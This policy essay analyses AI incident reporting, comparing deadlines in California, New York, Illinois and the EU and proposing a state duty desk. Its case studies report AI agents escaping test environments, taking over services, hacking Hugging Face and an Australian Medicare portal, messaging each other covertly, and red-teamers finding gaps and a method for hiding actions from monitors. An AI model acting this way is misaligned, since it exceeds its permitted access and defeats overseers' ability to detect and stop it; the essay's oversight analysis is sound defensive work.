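Spill and nuclear reports are easy to route because they come with a location. The National Response Center looks up the coordinator for that area. An AI agent, by contrast, may run in Oregon, under the control of a company in San Francisco, while attacking computers in six countries. But most AI incidents have a known developer, and some have a known victim. The government could assign a coordinator to each frontier developer, as the EPA does for each area. The coordinator would know the company's systems and have its engineers' home numbers. Calls about downloaded copies of a model, which no developer controls, would have to go to whoever can help the victim.

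There is no agreed severity scale for AI incidents, but the nuclear rules suggest how to manage without a perfect one. The triggers could describe the state of the developer's systems:

- An agent has gained access that nobody gave it.
- Monitoring of a running agent has failed, or the agent has switched it off.
- Someone has moved a model's weights out of secure storage without permission.
- The developer cannot find or stop every running copy of a model that is misbehaving.
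- The company is about to tell the press or another company about an incident.

An engineer could check most of these criteria in a few minutes without estimating catastrophic risk. The takeover OpenAI discovered on July 5 would have met the first, and the disabled monitoring it disclosed in October would have met the second.

The list would help much less with biological misuse. A user getting help with a pathogen produces nothing as obvious as a sheen on the water, and it takes a biologist to distinguish that user from a student. A developer would need a rule more like Enbridge's 10-minute limit. Its reviewers would have to call if they could not rule out a real attempt within a few hours.

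Simple triggers would produce many calls that need no action. Suppose 3,000 agents escaped test environments in three months, in line with the higher guesses about the summer of 2026. If each escape led to a call, a duty officer would take about 33 a day, less than half the National Response Center's load. Finding enough specialists to investigate them all would be much harder, so the officer would need a short set of questions to identify the few that could not wait until morning.

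An early report can be useful even when the cause is uncertain. Enbridge's first estimate of the spill was wrong because someone had used the wrong pipe diameter, but the National Response Center still alerted the right agencies. A hospital whose computers are failing can ask for help before proving that an AI agent is responsible. Developers will worry more about calling early, because a hasty report could look like an admission of fault. Letting them retract a notice, as nuclear licensees can, would help.

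The most serious difference is the lack of trained responders for AI incidents. The National Response Center has coordinators with legal powers, clean-up contractors and a federal trust fund that helps to cover agencies' costs behind it. No comparable organisation exists for AI. A small clinic with an AI agent loose in its network would need a security company that night and some way to pay for it. Without such help, the main effect of a faster call would be that officials learned of the problem sooner.

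Inexpensive drills could expose many of these gaps. A developer could try to shut down every copy of one model and time how long it took. Cal OES could practise reaching a rural water utility given only a network address. Someone would also have to check that the listed responders are close enough and available, which nobody seems to have done for Enbridge's contractors.

### An AI duty desk and what it might cost

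Emil Michael has an official plan for an early-warning system. How useful it is in an emergency will depend on who answers at night and whom they can call. CISA's operations centre could do the same job, as could the Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Europe.

California could start with the State Warning Center. Its controllers would take calls about AI incidents on the existing number, work through a one-page script and alert an AI specialist at any hour if the answers were worrying.

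A 2022 state budget proposal gives a rough idea of the cost. The governor proposed $8.1 million, of which $5.2 million would recur each year, and 19 posts to strengthen the State Warning Center, according to Cal OES's *Governor Newsom Releases May Budget Revision with Emphasis on Emergency Management*. The recurring money comes to about $270,000 per post each year, including any equipment and systems it would cover.

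| Option | Staff | Rough yearly cost in 2022 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controllers take the calls, and specialists take turns on call at night | 6 specialists | $1.6 million |
| A separate AI desk with one officer always on duty | 5 officers | $1.4 million |
| A separate AI desk with two officers always on duty, as at the NRC | 10 officers | $2.7 million |

Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. These cost figures are probably too low, because engineers who understand frontier models earn far more than most state employees. The first option still looks like the best value. Its specialists could spend their days reviewing the reports that Cal OES already receives under SB 53, so much of the cost would be for work the agency has to do anyway. California could also charge large developers for it, as New York and Illinois do.

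A separate desk might also go weeks without an urgent call, so its officers would get little practice. Controllers at the State Warning Center deal with emergencies every day and already know the counties. They lack knowledge of AI, but a colleague on call can supply it.

Cal OES publishes its spill reports in an online database, but SB 53 keeps AI incident reports confidential, so the controllers would need a separate log for AI incident calls. When they send alerts, they should tell a hospital what to disconnect without explaining how the agent got in.

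Hoaxes are also a danger. Someone posing as an OpenAI engineer could try to get a power company to shut off its own controls. The State Warning Center could keep a verified number for each frontier developer and call back before passing on a drastic request. This would add only a minute or two, provided the developer answers.

The desk would also need enough people to answer calls at busy times. Enbridge's supervisor spent six minutes on hold and had to call again. The delay made little difference to an oil spill that had been running for 19 hours, but an AI agent can do a lot in six minutes.

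A round-the-clock centre would be of little use in an AI emergency if the controller who took the call had no duty to tell anyone. Legislators could create that duty with the wording they already use for spills, "shall immediately inform", and list the agencies to be told about each kind of harm.

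## Reporting deadlines set against the speed of harm

Companies have between 24 hours and 15 days to report a serious AI incident, and the period usually starts only once someone there understands what has happened. The table compares the main routes, including two cybersecurity laws that apply to the victims of attacks.

| Route | Deadline | What starts it | Recipient | Must the recipient pass it on? | Can the recipient order action? |
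|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's ordinary report | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | Cal OES | No | No |
| Imminent-danger disclosure in all three states | 24 hours | The developer finds that an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | An authority the developer chooses | No | Depends on the authority |
| New York | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | The DFS office, DIGIT | No, but it must consider telling the attorney general | No |
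| Illinois | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General | No | No, though the Attorney General can sue |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office | No | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware | Market surveillance authority | Yes, to the Commission | Yes, including a recall |
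| NIS2, for organisations under attack in the EU | 24 hours for an early warning | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | National cyber response team or authority | Yes, for some cross-border incidents | The authority can instruct the victim, but not the model's developer |
| CIRCIA, for US infrastructure companies (not yet in force) | 72 hours | The company reasonably believes a serious incident has occurred | CISA | Yes, within 24 hours | No |

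Only two of these routes include both a duty to pass reports on and a power to order action. One has not started, and the other relies on victims to report, though they rarely know which model was involved in the attack.

### How fast an attack spreads

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system it accesses to a second. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A 24-hour reporting deadline is about 50 times as long as the average. In one intrusion the attackers began stealing data within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). These figures cover criminal intrusions with and without AI, so they don't show how much of the speed comes from AI, though CrowdStrike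 found that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89%.

OpenAI's agents took longer to break out when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but then spread widely. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling machines in several clusters. They shared Hugging Face's production credentials with other agents within half an hour of first obtaining them.

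The agents also found new flaws quickly. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that they had taken over an internal software service. It blocked the route they had used and brought a rebuilt version of the service online early on July 6. Less than 47 hours later, the agents reached the public internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt version. On July 19, they adapted a published exploit for a recently disclosed Linux flaw to the machine they were running on. Companies that take a week to install security updates would be exposed to agents like these for most of that week.

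No public body is likely to stop an attack that spreads in half an hour. The developer, the victim or the hosting company has to do that, probably with automated defences. A report to the government can still help the next victim or other companies with the same flaw, and it can prompt someone to ask whether the agents are still running.

### The delay in the July breach

The time from the start of a harm to the moment a responder hears of it has five parts:

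**Total delay = detection + recognition + reporting + assessment + onward transmission**

Detection ends when a person or a monitor first notices something wrong, and recognition ends when the company understands that it has a reportable incident. A reporting deadline limits only the time between recognition and the report. The responder also needs time to act after receiving the report.

In the July breach, the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face on July 11. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery, and staff connected it to Hugging Face on July 20. Detection therefore took eight days, and making the connection to Hugging Face took one more. The last row of this table uses July 20 as the date of discovery and assumes for the calculation that each deadline applied. In the other rows, the same deadlines run from two earlier warnings.

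| Starting point | 2 days | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 27: staff investigate an alert and let the hacking test continue | June 29 | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| July 5: OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service | July 7 | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | July 22 | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

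The intrusion ended on July 13, so a reporting deadline that started on July 20 could not have stopped it. California's November recommendations propose cutting the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Under that change, the report would have been due 11 days after the attack began instead of 24, which would still have been too late to help Hugging Face.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI's staff were already investigating, so a faster report to Cal OES would have made no difference here either.

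### Starting the deadline at suspicion

If the reporting period had started on June 27, every deadline except the 15-day one would have passed at least nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and even the 15-day report would have been due during the attack.

But starting the deadline at suspicion helps only if the suspected event is reportable. New York and Illinois already start theirs at a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, but an event usually counts as one only if someone has been hurt. On June 27 OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a hacking test were behind the strange network activity, but they misjudged how serious it was. A suspicion rule would have applied only if it covered a broader set of events, such as an agent gaining access that nobody gave it.

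A broad trigger makes false alarms a problem. Suppose a developer's monitors flag 1,000 events a month and ten turn out to be serious. If the developer had to report every flag, 99% of the reports would be false alarms. But if its reviewers could rule out 950 of the flags within a day and had to report only the rest, the recipient would get 50 reports a month, one in five of them serious, which an operations centre could handle.

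Under a similar internal rule, OpenAI expects staff who receive an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law could require companies to send the government a short notice when they decide to pause. That might make companies hesitate to pause a test, so the notice would have to be easy to send and retract.

### Three months to reach the Australian government

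In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how long each later step took. The table uses the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and recognition: OpenAI's security team documents the access | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | 54 days |
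| Reporting: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | August 12 to September 10 | 29 days |
| Assessment: the agency confirms the vulnerability | September 10 to 15 | 5 days |
| Onward transmission: the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | September 15 to about September 19 | 4 days |

The total delay was about 92 days. A 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have cut it by almost four weeks, but more than half of the delay came before any such deadline could start.

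OpenAI's choice of address also delayed the response. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works day and night, but OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They began trying to confirm the problem the following Monday. A phone call to the operations centre could have avoided most of this delay.

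The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, heard about the incident on September 15, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, although the original email had offered a briefing.

OpenAI says the agent did not access individual records, so the delay may have done little harm. But anyone else who found the same weakness could presumably have used it during those 12 weeks, so a prompt warning would have been useful even after the agent had finished its work.

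### Stolen weights and a long fraud

Reports are more likely to help with slower harms. In the earlier example, a developer discovers on March 3 that thieves have copied its model's weights. Suppose the theft took place on February 17, and on April 20 someone uses the model in an attack that injures a nurse.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer's report is due within five days, by March 8. If the AI Office takes two days to assess it and one to alert police and cloud companies, the total delay is 14 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 22 days, and the responders hear on March 11. That leaves them 40 days before the attack to look for the stolen model on rented servers, trace the thieves and warn likely targets. They would never be sure they had found every copy, but they might catch the group planning to use one.

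In California, the same theft becomes reportable only after the nurse is injured. Shortening the deadline to 48 hours would still not require a report before the injury, but removing the injury requirement would give responders more than a month to act.

Acting during a long fraud can still limit the harm, because each day saved spares new victims. Suppose criminals use a model to imitate people's relatives on the phone, and take $2,000 from each of 100 new victims a day for eight weeks. The developer notices the pattern on day 14 and is sure of it on day 18. Assessing the report takes two days, and passing it to banks and phone companies takes one more.

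If the developer reports within two days, the banks know on day 23, before 3,300 of the victims have lost money. If it takes 15 days, the banks know on day 36, when 2,000 victims have yet to lose money. The faster report could therefore spare up to 1,300 people a combined loss of $2.6 million. The real benefit would be smaller, because banks would not stop every payment at once.

The developer could close the criminals' accounts on day 18 without reporting anything, but the criminals could switch to another company's model the same afternoon. A bank that knows the script, however, can question a customer's transfer no matter which model was used for the call.

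SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report of this fraud, which causes no physical injury and costs far less than $1 billion. The EU's rules might treat it as serious harm to property, which must be reported within 15 days. A continuing fraud should have a shorter deadline, because delay adds victims at a fairly predictable rate.

### Training runs outside the monitors' view

A reporting deadline cannot start until someone notices the incident. From July 21 to August 11, two researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their unusually deep access, which included OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions.

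*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the exercise began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI told METR that it had monitored a subset of training between March and June, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The gap mattered because some of the agents' earliest misbehaviour occurred during training in May.

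The monitor also skipped the moments when an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that this left roughly 10% of the eligible activity of OpenAI's internal coding agents unmonitored between May and July. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could have put off a check indefinitely by continuing to work. The researchers could not determine whether any agent had done so.

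OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers, starting with probes of a model's internal activity and ending with human responders. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI says this system would have caught the first relevant activity in July and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

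If that is right, better monitoring would have done more than any of the reporting deadlines. The estimate is OpenAI's own, made in hindsight, and METR has not evaluated the company's fixes. But it is plausible, since the agents had been leaving each other messages for days.

A developer can detect an incident within minutes and still take hours to stop it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. This was much faster than the nine days in July, but the average criminal intruder would have reached a second system long before the run was stopped.

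Legislators could require developers to monitor every training run and test of a frontier model, and to tell the recipient of incident reports what share of their agents' activity the monitors cover. A regulator that knew about a gap in monitoring could be more suspicious of a developer's lack of reports. Without that information, a company that monitors its agents closely may seem more dangerous than one that barely monitors them, because it finds more incidents to report.

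### The case for a longer deadline

An early report can be wrong, and the recipient may act on its mistakes. The facts of the Medicare case, for example, are still in dispute. According to Bot Mutiny, the news site The Record found that the portal's own code sent visitors' queries to a guest service that required no login. If so, the agent may have done roughly what the portal's code directed it to do. A hurried notice that a health system had been hacked could have caused considerable alarm.

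OpenAI's notice was unreliable despite the delay. In an email to Services Australia four weeks after the security team had documented the access, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. It later said that the model had retrieved some. A security team would want to know about exposed credentials early, because it can cancel them in minutes. An earlier notice that listed credential access as unknown would have been more useful.

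False alarms are a stronger argument for giving companies time to report, at least for incidents that are already over. A recipient that gets 30 mistaken reports a week may read the next one less carefully. Waking someone at night over an agent that a developer stopped a month ago also has little benefit, unless the agent left a vulnerability open or might have copied itself elsewhere.

Developers also need their staff to contain the incident. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down six sets of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 unauthorised administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. Writing an analysis of causes would have taken those engineers away from this work, but a colleague who wasn't involved in the repairs could have made a five-minute phone call to report the incident.

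### Staged reports

The EU's NIS2 Directive addresses most of these objections by splitting the report into stages. The 24-hour early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the affected organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, the organisation must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and any technical signs of the intrusion. The final report, including the likely cause, is due a month after that notification.

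NIS2 also sets a deadline for the recipient. The national cyber response team or authority must reply without undue delay, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and must offer practical advice if the organisation asks for it. None of the three US state AI laws requires the recipient to reply. NIS2 also provides that notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability.

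The Code of Practice already has initial, interim and final reports, but it allows up to 15 days for the first. In the Medicare case, a 24-hour deadline would have made the first notice due by August 13, four weeks before the actual email. OpenAI says it held back because it wanted to finish investigating before it sent the agencies a full account. It now accepts that it should have told them its early findings, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for how it had handled its response.

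Three staged reports take longer to write than one, and the recipient has to match them up. The first could be a phone call or a five-question form, and a shared reference number would link the three. This seems a reasonable burden for a small developer, provided the law does not punish honest errors in the first report.

NIS2 is less useful as a model for deciding what to report. It counts an incident as significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption, but the disruption must be to the organisation's own services. An AI developer whose agents attack somebody else may suffer no disruption.

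### Near misses, warnings to victims and automatic alerts

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries use them to spot hazards early. The agents' first improvised messages in May would have been worth recording in one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. One such event might have looked like a curiosity, but with a shared record, several companies might have learned sooner that their test environments had similar weaknesses. Near misses seldom need an urgent call, so a monthly summary would usually be enough.

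A direct warning can reach the victim without waiting for a public body to assess the report and pass it on. On July 8 OpenAI's agents were already asking each other for material stored on Hugging Face, and on July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. If OpenAI had been watching and had phoned Hugging Face that day, Hugging Face could have cancelled the credentials before the attack began. The law should require a warning to any identifiable victim alongside the report to a public body. The warning has to reach someone on duty, or it may go unread, as the email in Australia did.

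Software could send the first alert automatically, which would save time at night. The simplest version would notify an operations centre when an agent reaches an outside system without permission and no staff member clears the alert within 30 minutes. Sending every flag to the government would overwhelm its staff with harmless events and expose much confidential research. Automatically stopping the agent would often be more valuable than automatically reporting it, and OpenAI is working on a way to end a test if the people it pages do not respond.

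Automatic alerts also depend on monitors that agents cannot tamper with. METR and Redwood Research found a method that would have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from OpenAI's monitor, including the method's own steps. Rein therefore argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security infrastructure. The July incidents left plenty of evidence because current models are still fairly bad at concealing their actions from people. For more capable models, developers should keep a second set of logs on machines that the agents cannot reach, and send alerts from there.
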